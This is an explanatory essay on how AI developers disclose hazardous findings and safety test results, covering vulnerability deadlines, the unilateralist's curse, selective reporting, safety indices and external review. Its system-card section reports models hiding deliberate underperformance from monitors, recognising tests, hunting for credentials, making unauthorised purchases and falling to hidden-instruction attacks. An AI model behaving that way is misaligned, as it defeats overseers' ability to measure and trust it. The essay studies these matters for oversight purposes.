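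Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI would often resemble the locks. For example, criminals had recently imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone to get money out of a company. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which is useful and which nobody can patch. Automatic detection of fakes helps only to a limited extent. Grover's developers found that once a detector had removed the fake articles it recognised, the rest were harder to catch. The main defenders are also often large technology companies, whose many AI researchers would probably have reached the insight without the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would increase misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases.

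This conclusion fits tools such as text generators better than it fits most findings about a particular model. If researchers find a way past the filters of a chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can change the filters for every user at once. If the same weakness is in an open-weight model, thousands of people may already have copies that nobody can recall. The finding might therefore be fit to publish after two weeks in the first case but not for years in the second.

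Later arguments have mostly concerned open-weight models. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that some highly capable models would soon be too risky to release openly, and they looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues effectively replied in 2024 that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people can already do with a search engine and existing tools. They found that few studies had measured it. A reviewer should ask for the same comparison, since a paper may describe something terrible but add almost nothing to what textbooks already contain.

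### How deadlines worked for software flaws

Software security itself has also changed since 2020. The best-documented record comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. For years, Google's researchers had reported flaws privately and let the software maker choose when to go public. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed. The team then gave makers 90 days, after which it would publish the flaw whether or not a fix existed.

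By July 2025, Project Zero had counted 2,131 flaws under this deadline. Makers had patched 95.5% of them within the deadline or a short grace period, and the other 95 had become public without a patch. This is a big improvement on the earlier record, though the figures are the team's own and there is no control group. Certain makers moved Google's reports ahead of those that had no deadline, so some of the improvement may have meant slower fixes for flaws other people reported.

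Publishing the 95 unfixed flaws apparently did little damage. Project Zero says this is because a report usually describes one part of an attack, and almost anyone able to complete the rest could have found another flaw instead.

AI has made that zone larger. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that language models help attackers find flaws faster and work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Project Zero used to give users 30 extra days to install a patch before it published the details, but it has dropped this period because it considers it pointless. The limit is a flat 90 days from the report, and will fall to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028.

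Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) made a similar change, cutting the company's window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made on or after January 1, 2027. The reason is that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by someone else running another. Google's *Expanding Transparency* gives some evidence for this, reporting that the company now gets 15 times as many duplicate flaw reports as in 2023. Part of that increase must come from growth in reports of every kind, so it isn't a clean measure of rediscovery.

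Fixing software flaws hasn't sped up nearly as much as finding them. Software makers told Project Zero that an abrupt change would expose users while companies were still improving their processes, and that a maker who can't meet a deadline may stop trying. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers will "burn out and give up". Project Zero's gradual schedule is a compromise between publishing sooner, because flaws are rediscovered faster, and giving overworked maintainers more time. It is too early to say whether it will work.

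Project Zero's deadlines work partly because a different company usually has to meet them. An AI company that finds a flaw in its own model can extend its own embargo whenever a fix runs late. A deadline would put similar pressure on the company only if the company announced the date in advance or an outsider set it.

### Questions for a reviewer

Shevlane and Dafoe's factors reduce to a few questions that a reviewer can ask a draft's authors. It helps to ask them about each risky passage separately, because the answers may be completely different for a table of results and its supporting appendix.

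- **Would attackers find it anyway?** The reviewer should have a particular attacker in mind. "A hostile state could work this out" doesn't settle much if the realistic danger is a disgruntled graduate student. If the finding is already on a public forum, withholding it achieves little.
- **Can defenders act on it?** Somebody should be able to name the defender and the action. For a chatbot's filter, the defender is the developer. For a weakness that several companies' models share, it is all of those companies, and they can't act until someone tells them.
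- **How quickly?** A fix that takes a week justifies a delay of about a week. If no fix is in prospect, waiting for one amounts to permanent secrecy, and the company should say so and defend it on those terms.
- **Does the method need the dangerous detail?** Readers can usually judge a test from its design, its sample size and its comparison group. They seldom need the most harmful answer that the model gave.

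A reviewer who can answer these questions can state their reason in two sentences, and the company can show it to the authors and, if necessary, to a government tester. A reviewer can't answer any of the questions with a commercial reason for withholding the paper.

### When one developer is enough to release a finding

Even careful reviewers make mistakes, and a harmful finding is more likely to get out when more people can each decide alone to publish it. Suppose five developers independently reach the same harmful finding, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly publishing it. The chance that all five withhold it is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes it is about 41%.

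*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) named the problem that arises when several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone. If each relies on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much. Likewise, the developer that publishes a finding is likely to be the one that most underestimated the harm.

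The journal version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), proposes that people in this position should give weight to what the others have concluded before they act alone.

The same arithmetic shows how vetoes can lead to too much secrecy. If five reviewers each hold a veto and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly using it on a harmless paper, they will block about 41% of harmless papers, even if every reviewer is reasonable. Many companies have a similar arrangement, in which legal, security, communications and product staff can each stop a draft.

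Whether it is worse to publish a harmful finding or to block a harmless one depends on how common harmful findings are and how much damage they could do. Suppose five of 100 findings are harmful. If any one of five developers can publish, about two of the harmful findings will get out. If any one of five reviewers can veto, almost none will, but the reviewers will also block about 39 of the 95 harmless findings. That would be a good trade if the two harmful findings could help start a pandemic, and a terrible one if they would only make a spam filter less effective for a week.

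A majority vote does better than either rule. It goes wrong only if at least three of the five make the same mistake. If each has a 10% chance of making it, the chance of that is under 1% for either kind of mistake. This assumes that the five judge independently. If they all rely on the same consultant, they will tend to be wrong together, and voting will help much less.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle of conformity. People who defied a consensus have done a great deal of good, and anyone who reports a danger that a whole industry would rather not discuss is acting unilaterally. The principle is most persuasive for detailed recipes, where a wrong release could be catastrophic and waiting does little harm. It is a weak reason not to disclose that a risk exists.

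### Options between silence and full release

A company can publish the summary and leave out the method, as a US advisory board recommended in the best-known dispute of this kind. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments.

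The plan depended on getting the missing details to flu researchers and health officials with a good reason to see them, and nobody had a workable system for that. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. The board examined revised manuscripts in March and changed its mind, voting unanimously to support publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

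Nobody has publicly tied an attack or an outbreak to either paper, but that doesn't prove that publication was safe, since the feared harm was always unlikely in any given year and enormous if it came. The episode is more useful as evidence about procedure, because the review began after the experiments were over and Fouchier had described his result at a conference. The board was therefore trying to contain a result many scientists had already heard. Flu researchers then paused this kind of work for about a year, and the US government brought in rules for reviewing such projects earlier. The lesson for an AI company is to decide, before a restricted version of a paper exists, who may see it.

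The usual model in software security is to delay publishing a flaw until it is fixed. This works for flaws in filters and other safeguards that a developer controls, but it is poorly suited to dangerous knowledge, because no patch will make the knowledge harmless.

In a staged release, a developer publishes a little at a time. OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2 over about nine months and watched for misuse between stages. The Brown students released their copy before the last stage, so the delay gave less protection than OpenAI had planned. Staging still makes sense, but only if someone is watching for misuse and would stop the next stage if they found it.

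Access on request means giving the full material only to people who ask for it and qualify. For a while, Grover's developers emailed the larger version of their model to researchers who wrote to them. This can work well for a small field, but it lets the company choose its own critics unless somebody else decides who qualifies. Each extra reader could also leak the material. By default, Project Zero does not share its unpublished reports with third parties, because it has seen such arrangements cause leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about who gets access.

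A company can also announce that a finding exists without describing it. Project Zero began a trial of this in 2025 (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team names the software maker, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. This gives attackers very little information but lets everyone else know when to start asking questions. An AI developer could similarly announce that it has a serious result about a named model, which authorities have seen it, and when a summary will appear.

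### Biological tests without the biology

Developers now routinely test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but publish little of the material behind the results. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4 describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring such a weapon, but it doesn't include the plans. Participants who had Claude Opus 4 without its usual safeguards scored about two and a half times as high as those with only ordinary internet resources.

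That omission is easy to defend. A state weapons programme wouldn't need the plans, but a person with some training and bad intentions might learn a lot from them, especially from the experts' corrections, and there is no quick way to counter a pathogen once somebody has made it. Defenders wouldn't gain much from publication, because the developer can strengthen its filters without it, and officials who want to tighten controls on dangerous materials can read the plans in private.

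A company can't cite the information hazard as a reason to withhold the design of the trial, because those details wouldn't help an attacker. Readers need to know how many people took part, what training they had, how long they worked, what the comparison group could use, and how much the graders disagreed. For example, a ratio of two and a half means little if each group had only a handful of people.

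Publishing the score may itself be a mild attention hazard, since people can use it to choose which model to misuse. For a closed model with good filters, that risk seems small compared with the benefit of letting governments and customers know about the danger. The risk is greater for an open-weight model, where a user can remove the safeguards. But the time to worry about that is before the developer releases the weights, because afterwards people will find out what the model can do whether or not the developer tells them.

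### The flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview

The largest recent disclosure case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Anthropic announced that capability openly, reported individual software flaws to the maintainers, and gave the model to a limited group of partners under a programme called Project Glasswing.

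By late May Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives totals and a few examples, and explains that publishing the partners' findings in full would put users at risk while so many flaws remain unfixed.

Attackers would probably have found the flaws anyway, though not at once. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models "have now arrived", giving as their example GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. By their account, defenders had a head start of about five months. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and benefits from the comparison, but the US government's testing centre had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities earlier that month.

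Defenders could fix the flaws only slowly. When Anthropic announced the model, fewer than 1% of the potential flaws had been fully fixed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's latest AI model identifies thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities*. Some maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Anthropic's public dashboard shows that by November 2, 2026, the company had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it and because more than 3,000 of the reports went out without independent review and may include false alarms. Even so, most of the flaws were still unfixed after most of the head start had passed.

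For months, outsiders had to take Anthropic's totals largely on trust. The dashboard partly addresses this by posting a hash for each finding. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can practically recover the document from the string, and changing a single letter of the document produces a different string. When Anthropic eventually publishes the details of a finding, anyone can check that they match the earlier hash. The hash doesn't show that the flaw was real or serious, and the dates in the list come from Anthropic's own records. Still, it is an easy way to stop a company from quietly rewriting a finding, and developers could use it for safety reports they aren't ready to release.

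Restricting the findings to partners also left out people with a legitimate need for them. Anthropic later let partners share findings outside the programme. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* says that financial regulators had privately pressed for this because the programme excluded most bank supervisors.

Anthropic has enforced its deadline less strictly than Project Zero has. In its November update, the company acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed the 90-day limit without public disclosure, and gave their maintainers 30 more days. Project Zero had extended its deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases. Anthropic was dealing with far more flaws, and publishing hundreds of unfixed ones together could have done real harm. But Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets the company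 adjust its deadlines for "exceptional remediation complexity", among other reasons, and Anthropic decides when that applies.

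## Writing a safety report that outsiders can check

Most of what the public learns about a new model's risks comes from system cards and risk reports. System cards are mostly collections of test results, while risk reports use evidence to argue how large the risks from a developer's models are. Anthropic wrote both for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) links to a separate report on the risk of sabotage.

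*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often published test results lack the basic details readers need to check them. The study gathered more than 100,000 results on 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and looked for the settings needed to repeat each test, such as the prompt wording and maximum answer length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported on the same thing, the outside testers supplied 16.6% of the settings and the developers supplied none.

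These figures come from a community database, which may omit some settings that the original reports included. Many of the benchmarks also measure general skill, not danger. Still, only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time, so it is useful to have a second organisation run the same benchmark.

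### What a reader needs to know

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed guide to reporting tests for dangerous AI capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed the standard with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They wrote it for chemical and biological benchmarks but think much of it applies to other dangers. STREAM covers only how well a company reports a test, so a report on a badly designed test could still meet the standard.

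A reader who wants to check a result needs to know:

- the exact version of the model that the testers used
- which safeguards they left on and which they switched off
- how many times they ran the test, and how much the results varied
- how much effort they put into drawing out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation, including the tools and time they gave it
- what result would have changed the company's conclusion, and whether the company fixed this before the test
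- how well people do on the same task, or why a comparison with people makes no sense
- which tests failed, broke or got dropped
- whether the model showed signs of recognising the test
- what the company removed from the report, and why

STREAM's summary checklist doesn't cover dropped tests or models that recognise when they are being tested. The 2026 model cards show why it should include both.

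The details about safeguards, attempts and elicitation matter most when a score is low. A model might score 15% on a test of dangerous chemistry because it knows little chemistry, because a filter blocked its answers, or because the testers gave it one attempt and no search tool. In the last two cases, a determined attacker might get far more out of the model than the testers did.

Some details are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give these to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The public then at least knows that someone outside the developer has seen the omitted details.

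### The list applied to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, alongside its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own rules. The company had promised beforehand to include more details of its safety testing in the card. The several cards Anthropic published in 2026 are a useful comparison. They have a reputation for being longer, and the blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called the card for an earlier OpenAI model "stingy" beside them, but a card's length is a poor guide to whether readers can check its claims.

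**Model version.** The results in OpenAI's card come from more than one version of Astra. Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deception in models, tested a near-final version, while the security company Gray Swan tested a version with its safeguards on. OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models may not match those published at launch, because they may come from later versions. A reader who compares two cards to measure progress could therefore be comparing the wrong versions. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) covers a single model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have different levels of safeguards, so readers have to check which name each result belongs to.

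OpenAI usually states whether the safeguards were on during a test. This matters because a company that reported results only with or only without safeguards could choose how impressive its progress looked. In one OpenAI test of simulated office work, Astra did something harmful that the user hadn't wanted, such as making an unauthorised purchase, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When both models had instructions about when to ask for the user's approval, as they do by default for ordinary users, the figures were 3.0% and 8.0%. Astra's rate was lower by a factor of more than five without the instructions, but less than three with them.

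An attack's success rate depends on how many attempts are counted. Gray Swan tested whether attackers could take control of Astra by hiding instructions in the material it reads. It estimated that attackers given 15 attempts would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for Sol. On OpenAI's own test of such attacks, Astra resisted 99.79%, averaged over individual queries. The two tests used different attacks, so these figures don't conflict, but a rate per attempt looks more reassuring than a rate over several attempts. An attack that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 15 independent attempts about 14% of the time.

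**Elicitation.** OpenAI gives many results at Astra's maximum reasoning effort, the setting at which the model thinks longest. It also discloses that Apollo had only three days for its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 corrects a statement that the model had a limit of one million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. It in fact had no limit. The correction matters because a low score is better evidence of low ability if the model could work for an unlimited time. Both companies had said in their safety policies that they would try to draw out their models' full abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found this intention in only 7 of 12 companies' policies.

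**Thresholds.** OpenAI's policy had a Critical level before Astra came out, and once OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach that level, it had to add protections even for its own staff's use of the model. A threshold is useful to outsiders when it can force the company to act, but less useful if the company can move it. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic had narrowed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model used to meet the threshold if it would significantly help attackers in general, but now it has to stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. Anthropic described the change as a revision in its policy and as a clarification in the card. The new threshold might describe the danger better, but Anthropic could settle the argument by also reporting whether the model crosses the old one.

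**Human baselines.** OpenAI mostly compares Astra's behaviour with Sol's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise argues that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This saves a lot of work when new models come out every few weeks. But any mistake about Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5, and readers have to find the earlier assessment to check either. Comparing two models also can't show how much either would help an attacker. Measuring that requires human participants, as in Anthropic's 2025 biology trial.

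In its card for Astra, OpenAI names two tests of hidden instructions that it no longer uses because recent models do too well on them for the scores to mean much. It also publishes results that count against Astra. The model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, Astra can hide deliberate underperformance from OpenAI's monitors when told to, and the monitors flagged it more often for searching for passwords and other credentials. OpenAI also reports that agents in internal testing contacted other agents working for the same user, and says that none of its published measurements capture this behaviour. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting more than good news, but no card can show readers that there were no other tests.

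**Recognising the test.** OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each of two models, Astra and Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol, so Astra may have behaved better because it recognised the test. On tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is a good check, but it can't detect a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

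Apollo found such awareness in about half of its samples when Astra ran at maximum effort, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Such awareness can also make bad results harder to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute saw Astra attack outside software suppliers in 60 of 499 simulated runs, but couldn't tell how much Astra's suspicion that the targets were fake contributed to the attacks.

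OpenAI and Anthropic both keep dated logs of changes to their safety reports. OpenAI's log for Astra records a chart that it deleted "to reduce confusion" and health scores that it corrected after finding a misconfigured test. The log doesn't include the old scores, so a reader would need a saved copy of the report to see how much they changed. Anthropic's log for Claude Opus 4.6 shows the old and new versions together. One entry corrects a score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Another changes a commitment about "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models", which Anthropic says was the original wording. The added word can determine whether the commitment covers a later model, and readers would probably have missed it without the log.

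### How selective reporting changes a result

Suppose 20% of new models have some hazard, and a test flags 80% of the hazardous models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are hazardous and 800 are safe. The test gives a clean result to 40 of the hazardous models and 720 of the safe ones. If a company always runs the test once and reports the result, a clean result lowers the chance of a hazard from 20% to 40 in 760, or about 5%.

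Now suppose the company runs the test three times and publishes only the best result. A hazardous model has a 20% chance of passing each run, so its chance of passing at least one of three independent runs is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Nearly every safe model will pass at least one. About 98 hazardous models and 799 safe ones therefore have a passing result to publish, so a model with such a result has about an 11% chance of being hazardous. That is twice the risk after a single run, though the published sentence might be identical. If the company publishes the best of ten runs, the chance is about 18%, and the reader learns almost nothing from the test.

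Full reporting would have been much more informative. If all three runs were clean, the chance of a hazard would be about 0.3%. If one was clean and two raised a flag, the chance would be about 78%. In that second case, a company could truthfully report the one clean run even though the model is probably hazardous.

In practice, three runs of the same test are rarely independent, because a model that hides its ability in one run will probably hide it in the next. As the runs agree more closely, the company gains less by choosing among them, and the figure for the best of three falls closer to the original 5%.

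Safety results can be skewed without anyone being dishonest, because a careful engineer who sees an alarming result suspects a bug and reruns the test, but accepts a clean result the first time. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tested several variants of a model to do well on particular general benchmarks, and they fear that something similar could happen with safety tests. They also give examples from other industries, such as the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

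### What silence gives away

A company can also publish nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that this should not help it, because outsiders will infer that it is hiding bad news.

In a simple example, five companies have run the same test and received danger scores of 1 (the safest), 2, 3, 4 and 5. Outsiders know that every company has a score but not what it is. A company can keep its score secret but can't lie about it. If all five stay silent, outsiders will assume each has the average score, 3. This makes the companies with scores of 1 and 2 look worse than they are, so they publish. Outsiders then know that the silent companies have scores of 3, 4 and 5, which average 4, so the company with a 3 publishes too. The company with a 4 then publishes, because outsiders would otherwise assume its score was 4.5. The company with a 5 has no reason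 to publish, but outsiders can infer its score because it is the only one still silent.

The argument that AI companies will publish safety results without being required to depends on outsiders knowing that there is a result. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that this kind of argument fails when outsiders aren't sure, because a company with bad news can pass for one with no news.

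The earlier test shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the company runs it at most once and publishes only clean results. If everyone knows that the company ran the test, silence means that the test flagged the model. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 160 hazardous ones and 80 safe ones, so the chance of a hazard is about 67%. If there was only a 50% chance that the company ran the test, silence usually means that it didn't. Of 1,000 models, 500 go untested, and 100 of those are hazardous. Among the other 500, the test flags 80 hazardous models and 40 safe ones. That makes 620 silent cases, of which 180, or about 29%, are hazardous.

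| Chance that the company ran the test | Chance of a hazard if it publishes nothing |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67% |
| 90% | 52% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 10% | 21% |

A company with a bad result thus has a strong reason not to reveal whether it ran the test. If it publishes the result, outsiders will put the chance of a hazard at 67%. If it says nothing and they think it was equally likely to have run the test or not, they will put the chance at 29%. They will also give 29% to an honest company that hasn't run the test, when the figure should be 20%, because they can't tell it from one hiding a bad result.

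Companies should disclose that a test exists even when they can't disclose the result. A notice as short as the ones Project Zero posts about unfixed software flaws would be enough.

A company has to disclose a test before it knows the result, or follow a rule that requires it to disclose every test of a certain kind. Otherwise it could mention only the tests that went well. Medicine had the same problem, and since 2005 leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a clinical trial unless its researchers registered it before they enrolled patients.

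Registration would be harder in AI because developers run automated tests all the time, and a list of every run would be useless. It would make more sense to register only the planned tests that bear on whether to release a model. A more serious problem is that registration could discourage testing. A company that registers a test and gets a bad result faces a figure of 67%, while a company known to have run no test stays at 20%. A register would therefore work best alongside a minimum set of tests that every developer has to run.

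### Grading the companies

Few readers will work through a list like this for every new model, so several groups publish scores. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected evidence up to June 3 from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts read this evidence, and the average of their scores determines each company's grade. The areas most relevant here are risk assessment and information sharing.

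| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

The risk assessment grade overlaps most with the checklist, since it covers elicitation, trials with people and outside review. The information sharing grade is less useful than its name suggests, because half of its ten indicators concern voluntary commitments, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company could improve on both without making any test result easier to check. The seven experts choose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential,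 so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. The index is useful for telling the top three companies from the bottom three, but a one-step difference between companies ranked next to each other means little.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how much companies disclose about their models overall, including topics like training data that have little to do with safety testing. The average score, out of 100, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The drop probably overstates the decline in disclosure, because the 2025 edition used new indicators and included some secretive companies for the first time.

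IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 on the index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. All five release open models, so a company can let anyone download a model and still explain very little about how it made or tested it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had an average between those two. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports for the index scored considerably higher, so the score partly measures willingness to fill in a long form.

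Safety frameworks fare worse. These are the policies in which companies set out their thresholds and what they will do when a model crosses one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because most used words like "severe" without a way to measure them.

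Nuclear power has had decades to develop its rules, so the low scores are unsurprising. A fairer comparison may be with what other AI companies already do. A company that matched the best of its peers on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that companies may do more or less than they write down. The scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, and the Future of Life Institute wants it to reverse its retreat from an earlier pledge to pause.

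### Safety arguments without peer review

Some developers and researchers want to go beyond lists of test results and write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear engineers have written them since the 1960s, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan listed 13 documents on safety cases for frontier AI and reported that none of the work on alignment safety cases had been through formal peer review. They think this is probably because the field moves too fast. The list is illustrative and consists mostly of proposed methods and sketches, plus two company policies. It shows that the instructions for writing safety cases haven't had the scrutiny that engineers in older industries would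 expect, but it doesn't show that companies released models based on unreviewed safety cases.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, found several flaws that a referee from their field might have caught. One template gives evidence for its claim that a system poses no new risk of cyberattack, but omits the reasoning that should connect the evidence to the claim. They also object that most of the work makes the case for safety only at release, based on tests that found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and the tests are only one part of the argument for its safety.

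Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher in the OpenAI leak dispute, has argued that developers should publish risk reports instead of safety cases, partly because someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The writer of a risk report can conclude that the risk is high. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case starts with a search for hazards, and that Greenblatt is describing a badly made one. But a company that wants to release a model next week is under pressure to make the kind he describes.

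Peer review also can't establish whether the executives who approve a release have understood the safety argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point out that a company used to need people who understood a system to write a good safety case for it. With AI tools and a tight deadline, it may now be able to produce a convincing document that nobody there fully understands. They propose that whoever makes the decision should sign a short statement of what they understand, what they don't, and whether the gaps matter. So far they have tried the idea only on paper, with a fictional robotics company and a published argument about AI catastrophe. They designed questions to test decision-makers' understanding but haven't yet asked any decision-makers to answer them.

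## Letting external reviewers and other companies see what the public cannot

Outsiders can check a safety argument much better if they see the evidence behind it, but some of that evidence would help attackers or rivals. The usual compromise is to show that evidence to an external reviewer, who tells the public whether it supports the company's conclusions. Readers then have to trust the reviewer, and how much trust is justified depends on the terms the reviewer and the company agreed on.

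Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, say that companies usually write these terms from scratch for each review and that the public rarely sees them. Developers can also substantially influence when a review happens, what it covers and what the reviewer publishes.

### Agreeing the terms

The company normally chooses its own reviewer, so it can shop around for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms to make this harder, along with disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a company it audits. Few organisations can do this work, and METR does a lot of it. Companies therefore have less room to shop around, but METR's blind spots affect reviews of several companies.

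The two sides then agree on the scope of the review. A narrow question can get a truthful and reassuring answer even when there is a serious problem just outside it. Reviewers are more independent if they can set their own questions, follow up what they find and publish a list of what they didn't examine.

An unredacted document is the easiest thing for a company to share, but it is still the company's own account. Reviewers with access to the model can run new tests, and those with access to its logs can see what it did in ordinary use. Staff can explain the logs and may contradict the official account. Reviewers should be able to choose their own sample of the logs and talk to staff in private. Otherwise, a company can steer them towards favourable evidence without lying.

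Payment from a company can compromise a reviewer's independence. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, which let it use their models for free. A fee doesn't make a review worthless, since financial auditors are also paid by the firms they audit. Taking a fee is safer if the reviewer discloses the amount and doesn't depend on one client.

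The company will also want to remove some material before publication. Restricting cuts to a short list of categories limits this power, as does marking each cut where it occurs. The most useful protection is probably the reviewer's right to say publicly whether the cuts affect the conclusions.

Finally, someone has to decide whether to publish the review. A company can reasonably ask to see a draft to correct errors and protect secrets. If it can also veto publication, the public may see only the favourable reviews, which has the same effect as publishing only the best of several test runs.

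### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models, acting on their own, would help cause a later catastrophe, for example by secretly undermining safety research or planting flaws in code. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic described the exercise as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy, and published the report with two reviews, one by an internal team and one by METR.

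METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what METR saw that the public did not. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an unredacted draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier tests of Opus 4's behaviour, and the evidence behind a decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. Anthropic staff also answered questions in writing and on calls.

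METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of the assumptions behind METR's assessment. One was that Anthropic hadn't penalised the model in training for writing down thoughts about deception or cheating. Such penalties can teach a model to leave those thoughts out of its written reasoning, which makes that reasoning a poor guide to what the model is doing.

Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This is the best evidence that the review was worth doing, because Anthropic had been wrong about a fact its argument relied on.

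METR had less success in checking the other answers. It got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's responses, and Anthropic openly called for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is a weak check on a company of that size.

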